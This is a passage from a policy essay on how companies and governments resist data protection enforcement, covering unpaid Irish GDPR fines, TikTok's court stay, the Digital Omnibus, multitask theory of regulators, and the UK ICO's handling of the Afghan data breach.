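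The same essay also makes the main case against such orders, under the subtitle "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened their own investigations in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force. By March 2026 none of them had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and the only fine had just been overturned. Other developers still don't know whether OpenAI's early training was legal, because no ruling on the question still stands.

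The order's urgency is also in some doubt. OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days earlier, and it had affected at most a few hundred people in Italy, while the block affected every ChatGPT user in the country. The wider objections, about training data and children, were serious but had applied equally in December. The best defence of the order is that the number of users was growing very quickly, so each month of delay exposed more people to the same problems. The essay describes the fine as too high but the underlying breaches as hard to dispute.

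So the legal weakness was mostly in the penalty, and the block itself worked reasonably well. An AI law could copy the block's better features. One senior official should be able to stop a product the same day, with a board confirming or cancelling the order within about a week, as the Garante's board did. The order should lapse after a fixed period unless the regulator produces evidence to renew it, and the company should be able to get a quick court hearing. Without these limits, a government could use a safety power to silence a chatbot that had embarrassed it.

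The law should also let the regulator act on evidence of danger, not only on breaches of rights, and cover the whole market at once. The AI Office's power to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models comes closer to this than anything in the GDPR.

National authorities that keep a role should be able to finish the cases they start, even if the company later opens an office in another country. A new developer that launches in Europe without an office might then face several cases at once in its first months there. That seems fair, because the company could avoid this by opening an office first.

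## How companies and governments resist enforcement

The most visible way for companies to resist a data protection authority is to go to court. OpenAI got Italy's fine over ChatGPT annulled, and most of the large companies Ireland has fined have not paid. Companies can also delay payment, lobby against the rules or get the law changed. A government can threaten other countries whose regulators pursue its companies.

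### Ireland's unpaid fines

By January 2026, Ireland's authority had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. In September, a €403 million fine against Google raised the total to about €4.5 billion, but the authority had still collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

The delay comes from Irish law, under which a fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it. If the organisation does not appeal, the Data Protection Commission asks a court to confirm the fine and then sends a payment notice with a 28-day deadline. If the organisation appeals, the commission cannot collect the fine until the appeal ends, according to the commission's *Fines*.

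Small organisations mostly pay their fines. The authority's list shows 21 collected fines, including €5,000 from a credit union and several from councils and universities. Meta's single payment of €17 million makes up about 85% of the money collected.

Des Hogan, who chairs the authority, told an Irish parliamentary committee that large platforms were appealing in all but two cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*. The exceptions are fines of €17 million against Meta and €450,000 against Twitter. The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* counts 13 challenges to 15 decisions. Google has since challenged its fine, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). A week later, The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges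 €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026) reported that Tinder had challenged its fine too, so companies also contest fines that are small by Irish standards.

A company can earn money by delaying payment of a fine. At an interest rate of 3%, Meta could earn €36 million a year on its unpaid €1.2 billion fine from May 2023, more than the Irish authority's budget for 2025. Unless a court adds interest to the fine, these earnings can cover the legal costs of an appeal, even one the company expects to lose.

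Even an unpaid fine has some effect. TikTok's Irish company has raised its legal provisions to more than €900 million, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600* (2026). Most of this is probably for its two Irish fines, which total €875 million. A company makes a provision when it thinks it will probably have to pay, which suggests that TikTok takes the fines more seriously than the collection figures imply. The Irish authority also says that none of its fines is uncollectable and that many of them depended on the WhatsApp case, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*.

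A simple remedy is to make companies deposit the fine or provide a bank guarantee while they appeal. The Rome court required a guarantee from OpenAI, and the European Commission already asks for either a deposit or a guarantee when it fines companies under competition law. The AI Office's fines should work much the same way, because an appeal against a Commission decision does not automatically suspend it.

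### What companies argue in court

Some companies sue before the regulator makes a final decision. In 2018 a Facebook user complained that Meta had not given him all the data it held about him. In October 2025 the Irish authority sent Meta a draft decision that proposed fines of €360 million to €430 million and an order to change how it answers everyone's requests for their data. Meta argued in court that a single complaint could not support such a broad penalty. The judge rejected all of Meta's grounds in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026).

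This ruling lets regulators use one person's complaint to correct a practice that affects millions. That would help a combined regulator get more out of the complaints it has to handle anyway. But the lawsuit added seven months to a case that was already seven years old.

In other challenges, companies dispute the authority's power to impose large fines at all. Meta argues that the Irish constitution allows only courts to impose such fines, according to Echo Live's *Meta challenge over €265m fines will not be heard*. TikTok argues that its €530 million fine is severe enough to be a criminal penalty, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025). If a court accepted either argument, Ireland might have to redesign its whole system of fines.

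In Britain, TikTok argued that its service exists partly to encourage artistic expression, so the regulator needed a court's permission before fining it. One tribunal rejected this argument in July 2025 and a higher one did so in July 2026, according to *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok*, from Monckton Chambers, where the regulator's lawyers practise. The rulings settled only this preliminary point.

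According to the Data Protection Commission, LinkedIn's appeal against a €310 million fine has also begun with preliminary questions, including how closely a judge may re-examine the authority's decision and whether a company can bring new evidence. These questions are reasonable, but Irish law should have answered them clearly in the more than seven years since the GDPR took effect. A new AI law should answer them in its text, or the first companies penalized will spend years litigating them.

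Public bodies also resist enforcement, and when they appeal, the state pays the lawyers on both sides. Ireland's parliament refused to give someone their data in 2018, then appealed when the authority ordered it to comply. It dropped the appeal in November 2025, after dealing with the request. The authority fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 in June 2025 after an inquiry into facial matching for a public services card, and lists the department's appeal as pending.

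All this litigation takes staff and money. Hogan told the committee that the authority faced "very well-resourced legal teams" and asked whether the state wanted similar teams of its own. A regulator could not match every company's spending, but one that cannot afford good lawyers may start to choose its cases based on who is likely to sue.

### How TikTok kept an order on hold

In April 2025 the Irish authority ordered TikTok to bring its handling of Europeans' data into line with the GDPR within six months, or stop giving staff in China access to that data. In Ireland an appeal automatically suspends a fine but not an order like this one. TikTok therefore asked the High Court to suspend the order until its appeal was decided.

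TikTok said that complying would cost billions and disrupt its business. The authority replied that the fundamental rights of 159 million monthly users were at risk. The judge sided with TikTok in November 2025, finding that "the evidence of loss is robust" while harm to rights was "far from certain", as quoted in Irish Legal News' *High Court*. His two main conditions were that TikTok tell its users about the decision in plain language and do what it could to have its appeal heard by March 2026.

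The judge also considered whether TikTok could recover its losses if it won. It probably could not, because Irish law protects the authority from being sued. This protection strengthened TikTok's case for a stay.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stay on 30 April 2026. It agreed that Irish law governed the question and that a judge must weigh irreparable harm to the company against damage to the public interest and other people's rights, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok*.

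In June, fourteen months after the authority's decision, the High Court decided most of the appeal. It upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law but cancelled the order, because the authority had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer security measures made no difference (Arthur Cox, *The TikTok Decision*, 2026). That left no order in force, and the authority has to reconsider what to order. Hogan said any new sanctions would start the process afresh and that TikTok could appeal again (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*).

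### Telling proper review from attrition

Some appeals are legitimate. A regulator that can impose €1 billion fines will sometimes be wrong, and people's civil liberties also depend on courts that can overrule public bodies. The June ruling against the Irish authority found real errors, and a decision that ignores relevant evidence should be overturned.

Amazon's case in Luxembourg is another example of proper review. The country's data protection authority, the CNPD, opened an investigation in 2019 after a complaint from France, and in 2021 fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising. A lower court upheld the fine in March 2025, according to Paperjam's *€746m fine*, but a higher court annulled it on 12 March 2026. By then the Court of Justice had issued new rulings on when authorities may impose fines, and the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon had been at least negligent. An Amazon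 spokesperson said the court had "recognised our position", as quoted by Chronicle.lu. The court did so on the fine, but it still agreed with nearly all of the CNPD's analysis of Amazon's practices, according to the CNPD (2026).

Attrition means using procedure to exhaust the regulator or postpone the result. A fairly good test is whether the company wants a ruling soon. By that test, Meta was using attrition when it asked to pause its appeal until WhatsApp's case ended, and again when it sought a separate trial of the questions LinkedIn had already raised. The High Court refused the separate trial but granted the pause, which the Court of Appeal later overturned. TikTok is harder to classify because it won a stay but had to commit to pursuing its appeal quickly.

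| Case | What the company challenged | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Luxembourg | €746 million fine and an order | Main findings upheld; fine annulled in March 2026 |
| TikTok, Ireland | €530 million fine and an order on data transfers | Findings upheld; order cancelled in June 2026; size of the fine undecided in July |
| Meta, Ireland | Draft decision with fines of up to €430 million | Meta lost in May 2026 |
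| TikTok, UK | The regulator's power to fine it | TikTok lost in 2025 and 2026 |
| Google, Ireland | €403 million fine | Challenge began in November 2026 |
| Tinder, Ireland | €11 million fine | Challenge began in November 2026 |

These cases suggest that data protection authorities usually get the law right and more often make mistakes in setting the penalty. Regulators can correct poor reasoning about a penalty, but each correction takes another year or more, which lets a company benefit from delay even when it loses on the law.

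### Lobbying in Brussels

The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated these totals from organisations' declarations in the EU's transparency register. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*).

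The same groups estimate that 890 people lobby full time on technology policy in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. That is about six times the staff of the AI Office. The comparison is slightly unfair because the lobbyists cover every digital law, and some of them work for small companies or argue against the largest ones.

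Large technology companies spent €73 million on lobbying in 2026, ahead of banking at €66.7 million, according to a newer count reported by Pisonero Hernández in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*. This count covers only the biggest spenders, so its lower total does not mean that lobbying has halved since 2025. On the same measure, technology spending has grown by nearly 60% since 2020.

Spending figures show lobbying effort but not influence. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that the two campaign groups go further. They claim that the EU's current plans to loosen its digital laws resulted largely from lobbying, because the Commission adopted many of the industry's main messages. This overlap is evidence of influence but not proof, since many European governments and small businesses also wanted simpler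 rules, and the Commission might have proposed much of this anyway.

### Changing the law

A company that wins in court usually escapes one penalty. If it persuades legislators to change the rule, neither it nor its competitors will face future cases under the old one.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the AI Act and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented the package as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

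The case for simplification is fairly strong. Many companies have to report the same security incident to several authorities under different laws, and small firms struggle with paperwork that a large platform can hand to its lawyers. Even a critic such as Berjon accepts that European rules have become complex faster than they have become useful. But Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* finds that only a few of the Commission's provisions would simplify the law, while more would work against the Commission's own aims.

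The most disputed proposal would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data. The law doesn't cover information outside that definition, so the authorities would have kept their powers but been able to apply them to less information. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS jointly urged legislators to reject the change, although they supported other parts of the package, such as simpler reporting of data breaches.

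The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition but make it easier to train AI on personal data, and must now negotiate with the European Parliament (White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The GDPR part is therefore not yet law.

Neither side is happy with this position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, argues that it often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states are retreating from simplifying the GDPR. The industry evidently did not get everything it wanted, which counts against the idea that lobbying money simply buys laws.

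The Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse requests for personal data when the purpose is not data protection. This could relieve authorities such as Ireland's, where most complaints about access arise from other disputes. But Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the package would weaken workers' data rights, and the Commission proposed it without a full impact assessment, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026).

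The AI part, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the AI omnibus), moved faster. It postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards for compliance were late and that some countries had not yet appointed their authorities. The EDPB and the EDPS supported help for smaller companies but were concerned about the delay and opposed a plan to drop the public registration of some systems.

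The postponed duties cover AI that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps decide who receives benefits, and they contain most of the Act's protections for individuals. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule in August 2026. The EU therefore delayed much of the rights work by 16 months while the safety work went ahead. It had decent reasons, but a combined regulator could easily have half of its work delayed in the same way.

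### Pressure from foreign governments

The Trump administration says EU digital laws unfairly target American companies (TechCentral.ie, 2025). In August 2025, President Trump threatened countries that kept such rules with extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips.

A tariff puts pressure on a regulator indirectly. It falls on carmakers, farmers and others who have nothing to do with the case, and they ask their own government to end the dispute. Enforcing the law now costs the country more, even though the company's conduct is just as unlawful as before.

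In early September 2025, press reports citing unnamed sources said the European Commission was holding back a competition fine against Google because the EU trade commissioner objected. A few days later, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. If the reports were right, the objection delayed the decision by less than a week. Outsiders cannot know whether it also affected the size of the fine, or which other cases the Commission decided not to open.

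The American complaint has some basis, since most of the companies that Ireland has fined heavily are American. But the largest platforms are mostly American too, and Chinese-owned TikTok accounts for about 22% of the €4.04 billion in fines.

An independent data protection authority can more easily ignore such threats than the Commission can, because it does not negotiate trade agreements. But it is not immune, since its government still sets its budget. Foreign governments can also target regulators personally, and EU guarantees of independence cannot protect them from that. In December 2025 the US imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms.

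### What enforcement changed anyway

Amazon is the clearest example of a company that changed its conduct without paying a fine. The Luxembourg authority had fined it and ordered it to bring its targeted advertising into line with the GDPR. The higher court noted that Amazon had complied with the order before the hearing, so there was nothing left to decide about the order. The fine is gone, at least for now, but people in Europe have the protection the case was meant to secure.

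Google had changed how it handles user data before Ireland fined it in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026), though it may have made some of the changes for reasons other than enforcement. The earliest complaints dated from 2018, so some users waited about eight years for a decision.

In December 2022, while the Irish inquiry was under way, TikTok's privacy policy named China as a place from which staff could access users' data, which its October 2021 policy had not done. In 2023 the company introduced independent monitoring of remote access, according to RTÉ's *TikTok EU-China data transfers should be allowed during appeal, Supreme Court confirms*. The inquiry seems likely to have encouraged both changes, although political suspicion of TikTok was also growing.

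The share of fines collected is therefore a poor measure of whether enforcement works. A company can delay paying a fine at almost no cost, but it may find obeying an order easier than continuing a disputed practice through years of investigation. This is mainly true when obeying costs little compared with the business at stake. TikTok fought an order that would have cost it billions to obey.

### Stopping a model worth billions

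An order to withdraw a leading AI model would resemble the TikTok order much more than the Amazon one. The developer would ask a court to stay the order on the first day, and this is probably the form of resistance that matters most to a safety regulator. A fine for a dangerous model can wait several years for a court ruling, but if a stay keeps the model on the market during those years, the regulator has failed even if it eventually wins the case.

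The TikTok ruling is a worrying precedent because the judge compared a well-documented loss with an uncertain harm, a comparison that almost every safety case will involve. Suppose that a pause would cost a developer €400 million, and that the regulator's testers see a 1% chance of the model enabling an attack that does €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion, 2.5 times the cost of the pause. But the developer can prove its loss with its accounts, while the regulator has to admit that the attack will probably never happen.

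The AI Office may be in a stronger position than Ireland's authority. Appeals against its decisions go to the EU courts, which grant a stay only if the company faces serious and irreparable harm, and they usually treat financial loss as reparable. But the Irish judge thought TikTok would have won its stay under the stricter EU test too.

An AI law could reduce the problem by requiring judges to weigh the severity of a harm as well as its likelihood. It could also entitle a developer to compensation if the regulator stops its model without good grounds. The developer could then no longer argue that its losses were beyond repair, although a government facing a large bill might discourage the regulator from acting at all. A cap on compensation would limit that danger.

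The regulator would also have to avoid the Irish authority's mistakes and answer the developer's main evidence in writing. It can hardly write a thorough answer on the day it discovers a danger, so the law should accept brief reasons for an order that lasts a few weeks and require full reasons for a longer one.

Foreign pressure probably comes next in importance. Stopping an American model would affect every European business that relied on it and what the US government sees as its national interest, so the US could threaten tariffs or chip restrictions within hours. Changing the law takes longer, but a developer that expected an order to stop its model could lobby in advance for a higher standard of proof or a narrower power. Unpaid fines would matter least, since a fine cannot take a dangerous model off the market.

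## Competing duties inside one authority

A regulator with two duties can neglect one of them even without outside pressure from lobbying, lawsuits or tariff threats, because its staff have limited time and earn more credit for some results than for others.

### The multitask model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. An employer, called the principal, hires an agent to do two tasks. The principal can't watch the agent all day, so it rewards the agent for the results it can measure. More effort on one task leaves less for the other.

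If the principal can measure the first task accurately and the second hardly at all, a bonus for the first makes the agent do more of it, partly by working harder and partly by taking time from the second. The agent takes more time from the second task when the bonus is larger.

A simplified numerical version shows how strong this effect can be. A regulator has 100 staff, of whom *a* handle complaints and *b* test AI models. The output of each task grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, so returns diminish. The public values both outputs equally, but parliament and the press give managers *c* units of credit for each unit of complaints work and *s* units for each unit of testing. Managers who want the most credit will maximise *c*√*a* + *s*√*b*, which they do by setting *a*/*b* = (*c*/*s*)².

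| Credit for complaints compared with testing | Staff on complaints | Staff on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 |
| Twice as much | 80 | 20 |
| Three times as much | 90 | 10 |

A moderate bias in credit therefore produces a large bias in staffing. Without diminishing returns, the managers would move everybody to complaints as soon as complaints earned slightly more credit.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the principal may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus. This works if the agent will put some effort into both tasks anyway, for example out of professional pride. They also found a case for giving one person the easily measured tasks and another person the rest, so that a bonus for the first person doesn't draw effort away from the second person's work.

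### Which goals agencies neglect

Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, applied this theory to US government agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), with Congress as the principal. Biber predicted that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and that conflicts with a more measurable one. If work on the hard-to-measure goal also helps with the measurable one, the agency has no reason to avoid it.

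Many agencies have goals that conflict in this way. The US drug regulator has to approve new medicines quickly and keep unsafe ones off the market. The Forest Service has to supply timber and protect wildlife, and some observers accuse it of putting timber first. Timber output is easier to measure than populations of rare animals, which are hard to find.

According to this theory, even honest, hardworking officials who share all of Congress's aims may neglect some of them. Congress can't be sure that they share its aims, so it judges them by the results it can see, and they respond to that. A law that only protects a regulator from industry and ministers will therefore not solve this problem.

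Biber acknowledges that the theory, which was developed for companies, fits government less neatly. Congress can't pay an agency a bonus for each species it saves. It can hold unpleasant hearings, change the agency's budget or take away part of its work, but these methods are blunt and take up legislators' time. An agency could also look for better ways to measure the neglected goal, but Biber doubts that many will, because some goals depend on subjective values and agencies recruit people committed to the main mission.

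Biber describes five remedies, each with a drawback:

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature takes the decision back | Legislators settle the conflict between the goals themselves | They delegated the work because they lacked the time |
| Split the agency | Each goal gets its own body | Often impractical when the goals are closely connected |
| Require better measurement | The agency must collect information about the neglected goal | Staff may resist a change to the agency's mission |
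| Let another agency comment | A second body argues for the neglected goal | The first agency can ignore it |
| Let another agency block decisions | A second body enforces a minimum standard | More litigation and delay |

US wildlife law uses the last remedy. Other agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service so that their projects do not drive a species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce this. A data protection authority has a similar role towards the police. Its advice on draft laws is more like the weaker remedy of letting another agency comment.

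### Tests on American regulators

After a disaster, politicians often blame the regulator's mixed duties and break it up. In *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard doctoral thesis, Carrigan (2012) tested whether this blame is justified by comparing US regulators that also had substantial non-regulatory work, such as collecting revenue, with agencies that did not combine the two.

Carrigan measured performance using the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to score federal programmes under President George W. Bush. He compared agencies' average scores for meeting goals, then used regressions to allow for other differences between agencies. Regulators with several purposes scored worse. He also used a survey of federal employees to measure how clear each agency's priorities were to its staff, and concluded that unclear and conflicting goals affect how these regulators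 behave.

The result is useful, but it doesn't show that combining purposes caused the low scores. Congress did not assign duties at random and may have combined them where the work was already difficult. The budget office also works for the president, so its scores may partly reflect what the administration wanted from each programme. An agency whose goals are hard to measure would also find it harder to earn a good score, however well it worked.

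A combined agency can perform poorly and still be the better choice. It should be compared with two separate agencies that have to do the same connected work, not with a single-purpose agency that has an easier job. In Carrigan's formal model, a politician weighs the confusion from combining two functions against the coordination lost by separating them. If the tasks depend heavily on each other, separating them can do more harm than good.

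His main case was the Minerals Management Service, which the US Department of the Interior created in 1982. It oversaw the safety of offshore drilling, promoted the development of offshore oil and gas, and collected the government's revenue from them. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which BP was leasing, led to a spill of several million barrels of oil in the Gulf of Mexico. A leading explanation at the time was that an agency with an interest in oil production and revenue had been too lenient with the industry.

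About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the department would break up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". The department moved revenue collection to a new office by October 2010 and separated safety from development a year later.

Carrigan studied where the agency's staff worked, how its budgets changed between 1983 and 2009, and what Congress asked its officials about at hearings. The revenue staff were mostly in Colorado, while the Gulf drilling operation was run from Louisiana, so the two sides were already fairly separate. He gave more weight to politics than most critics, since elected politicians and much of the public wanted more offshore oil. If he is right, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure and might have been just as lenient.

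The agencies Carrigan studied combined regulation with non-regulatory work, whereas a combined AI regulator would have two regulatory duties, preventing catastrophes and protecting rights. An agency that collects oil revenue has a reason to want more drilling, but neither AI duty gives the regulator a reason to want more AI, so the conflict of interest should be weaker. The two duties would still compete for staff, money and the regulator's leaders' attention.

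The US Federal Reserve is a closer comparison, because it supervised the safety of banks and enforced consumer protection rules. After the financial crisis, Congress moved consumer protection from the Federal Reserve and several other agencies to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau is formally inside the Federal Reserve but has its own head, appointed by the president. Congress left bank supervision where it was. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, and others told Congress that the Federal Reserve's expertise made it the right body to oversee large banks. Congress evidently thought consumers' rights needed a separate agency more than bank safety did.

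### Britain's list of secondary duties

Britain has recently written several competing considerations into the law that governs its data protection authority, which until September 2026 was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added section 120B to the country's main data protection statute. Under *Duties in relation to functions under the data protection legislation*, as the section is titled, the Commissioner must have regard to any of these matters that seem relevant:

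- the desirability of promoting innovation
- the desirability of promoting competition
- the importance of preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime
- the need to safeguard public security and national security
- the fact that children may be less aware of the risks to their data and of their rights.

A regulator with a duty to "have regard" to something must consider it, but may still decide against it. According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), all five matters rank below a principal objective, which is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use it.

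This ranking should settle a direct conflict. If a hospital wanted to give patients' records to an AI developer with no safeguards, the regulator couldn't approve it on the grounds that the project was innovative. But most of a regulator's choices are less direct, such as which companies to investigate, whether to fine or warn them, and how much time to spend advising businesses. The law requires only an "appropriate" level of protection, so a regulator can be lenient for the sake of innovation or security without openly ranking them above privacy.

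Critics say this has already begun. In November 2025, more than 70 organisations, academics and data protection experts wrote to a parliamentary committee (Statewatch, *Inquiry needed over lack of enforcement against "egregious and repeated data breaches"*, 2025). They objected that the ICO proposed to treat its duty to promote growth and innovation as grounds for tolerating some breaches of the rules on online advertising. The ICO was still consulting on the idea then, so this is evidence of its thinking more than of its actions.

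The 2025 Act's reporting rules could matter more than its ranking of duties. The regulator must publish performance indicators every year, along with a report on its investigations, how long they took and which powers it used. In the multitask model, agents direct their effort towards what the principal measures. Counting investigations would make it harder for the regulator to neglect enforcement unnoticed, while counting the businesses it advised would draw staff towards advice.

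### The Afghan data breach

The ICO's decisions not to investigate a leak at the Ministry of Defence show that a regulator might not enforce the law when doing so conflicts with national security. The decisions came before the 2025 Act, so section 120B did not cause them.

In February 2022 an official at the ministry emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. It seemed to contain information on about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*. But the file contained hidden details of about 18,700 applicants, many of whom feared the Taliban because of their links with British forces. It also named many of their relatives, and Erdos's *How Exposed?* puts the number of people at risk at almost 100,000.

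The ministry found out in August 2023, after part of the list had appeared on social media. On 1 September the High Court granted a super-injunction, which bans reporting of both a secret and the order itself. The judge went further than the ministry had asked, according to the New Law Journal's *List put Afghans at risk of Taliban reprisal*. The order stayed in place until 15 July 2025. The government set up a secret resettlement scheme with an estimated eventual cost of about £850 million, according to the BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak*.

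The ICO was one of the few bodies that knew. Erdos, a Cambridge law professor, reconstructed its part from a memorandum that the ICO wrote after the secrecy ended:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 August 2023 | The ministry tells the ICO that there has been a serious breach, but gives no details |
| 8 September 2023 | An ICO official attends a meeting and receives the super-injunction |
| 5 December 2023 | Deputy Commissioner Stephen Bonner decides that the ICO can't independently investigate |
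| 26 June 2024 | The ICO meets the ministry, after which Bonner decides that it need take no further action |
| 3 July 2024 | The ministry sends the ICO a first plan for handling publicity |
| 19 September 2024 | Bonner informs the Commissioner, John Edwards, of the June decision |
| 15 July 2025 | The High Court lifts the super-injunction |

The ICO did not record either decision at the time. Edwards told MPs that his staff could not take notes at the ministry's briefings because the material was classified, and that the ICO's systems made it difficult to store. The ICO wrote down a formal decision only after the super-injunction ended, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Information and data security across government* (2025).

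The ICO had acted quite differently over an earlier leak from the same part of the ministry:

| | Emails, 2021 | Spreadsheet, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The sender let recipients see each other's addresses | The sender overlooked hidden data |
| Applicants exposed | Hundreds | About 18,700 |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Penalty | £350,000 | None |

The ICO fined the ministry for the emails in December 2023, the same month it decided not to investigate the spreadsheet. Edwards said at the time that the ICO had to apply the law's full sanctions to breaches that put lives at risk.

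The comparison fits the multitask theory well. The email leak was public, so the ICO would get credit for investigating it and complaints if it did not. While the spreadsheet was secret, the people affected could not complain and newspapers could not ask what the regulator was doing. Investigating it would have used up scarce staff time and some of the ministry's goodwill, and almost nobody would have known.

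But secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. The ICO was enforcing less in general, with 43 investigations under Britain's version of the GDPR in 2024/25. Erdos calculates that this was 85% fewer than the year before. That year it issued two fines under the law, compared with more than 250 each in Germany and Spain. Since 2022 it had also preferred to work with public bodies and reprimand them rather than fine them. It might have treated the spreadsheet leniently even if everyone had known about it.

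### Edwards's defence

Edwards argued that a formal investigation would have hindered the ministry when it urgently needed to protect people. Investigations can take years, and he thought the ICO could improve the ministry's practices faster by asking questions and suggesting lines of inquiry. The ministry's own review had been thorough, and the main facts were already known. The ICO also didn't think another fine would achieve much. In the ICO's *2022 Ministry of Defence Data Breach* (2025), a letter to the committee's chair with his letter to ministers attached, Edwards wrote that fines often take money from public services and so hurt the people who rely on them.

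He also had a practical reason. Much of the evidence was top secret, and few of his staff had the security clearance to see it. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the shortage was his responsibility. But he said the ICO would not have investigated even with plenty of cleared staff, because it could use its resources better elsewhere.

The resource argument would be more convincing if the ICO had worked out the cost. Through a records request, Hersey (2025), in *UK's ICO made no calculations in decision not to enforce*, learned that the ICO had calculated neither what it had already spent on the case nor what a full investigation would need. A regulator doesn't need a detailed budget for every case it turns down, but a page of figures and reasons seems a modest requirement for a leak that endangered thousands of people and led to a secret resettlement scheme.

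Another criticism at the hearing was that the ministry had not learned from earlier breaches. Edwards replied that the two leaks happened close together, which partly answers the criticism. The official sent the spreadsheet only about five months after the emails, long before the ICO had finished investigating them. It is also reasonable for a regulator to stay out of the way in the first weeks of an emergency.

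That reason grew weaker over time. By June 2024 the emergency was ten months old, and the super-injunction expressly allowed the ICO to take any steps in private it thought appropriate. According to Erdos, the ICO itself said the classified material would only have caused "additional handling difficulties". The ministry had answered some of the ICO's questions by email, which makes it harder to see why the ICO couldn't keep a single written note of its decision.

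The ICO also relied on its understanding that the spreadsheet was a one-off mistake. The unit that handled Afghan applications had 49 data breaches by August 2025, seven of them serious enough to report to the ICO, according to a parliamentary report summarised by EIN. A formal investigation could have checked how common such mistakes were. Kit Malthouse, one of the MPs, added that a full investigation is a deterrent, because an organisation that has been through one will try to avoid another.

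### What Parliament did

In their letter, more than 70 critics, including Erdos, asked the committee for an inquiry into the ICO itself. They argued that weak enforcement had encouraged more breaches, and cited an ICO review of its new approach to the public sector, which found that reported breaches had risen by 11% on average after the approach began. This is fairly weak evidence, because public bodies may have become better at noticing and reporting their mistakes. The critics' point about the missing records is much harder to answer.

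The committee opened an inquiry three days later, on 24 November 2025, but it concerned data security across government. By early March 2026, UK Parliament's *Data security across government* (2025) listed only letters as publications. In January the ICO and the government had signed a memorandum of understanding on data handling, The Independent reported.

On 30 July 2026, the Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) called the leak "a foreseeable systemic failure" by the ministry and found that secrecy and "inadequate challenge" had made the response worse, according to Markson's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026). The committee recommended that secret, high-risk operations face outside challenge earlier. The ICO was well placed to provide that challenge, since it knew about the leak when most MPs did not.

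Edwards resigned in June 2026 after an unrelated workplace investigation into his conduct. On 30 September the Information Commission replaced the ICO, with the same role and powers. Under the old law one person held all the regulator's powers. The Commission's board members share responsibility for decisions, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) explains. This could help in a case like the Afghan leak, where a deputy made the decision and gave the Commissioner only an outline. But a board can question a secret decision only if its members have security clearance and somebody tells them about it.

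### Europol's data and the law that saved it

The same conflict between security and data protection arose in a dispute over Europol, the EU's police agency, but there different institutions defended each side. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees Europol's use of personal data but has no responsibility for catching criminals.

National police forces send Europol very large datasets, such as the contents of seized phones and servers. Under the rules at the time, Europol could keep data only about certain groups, including suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. But it was storing a lot of data without checking whether the people in it belonged to these groups. The EDPS opened an inquiry in 2019 and formally admonished Europol in September 2020, but Europol still set no clear time limit for sorting the data.

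On 3 January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to sort new data within six months of receiving it, and to delete whatever it hadn't sorted by then. Europol got a year to deal with the data it already held.

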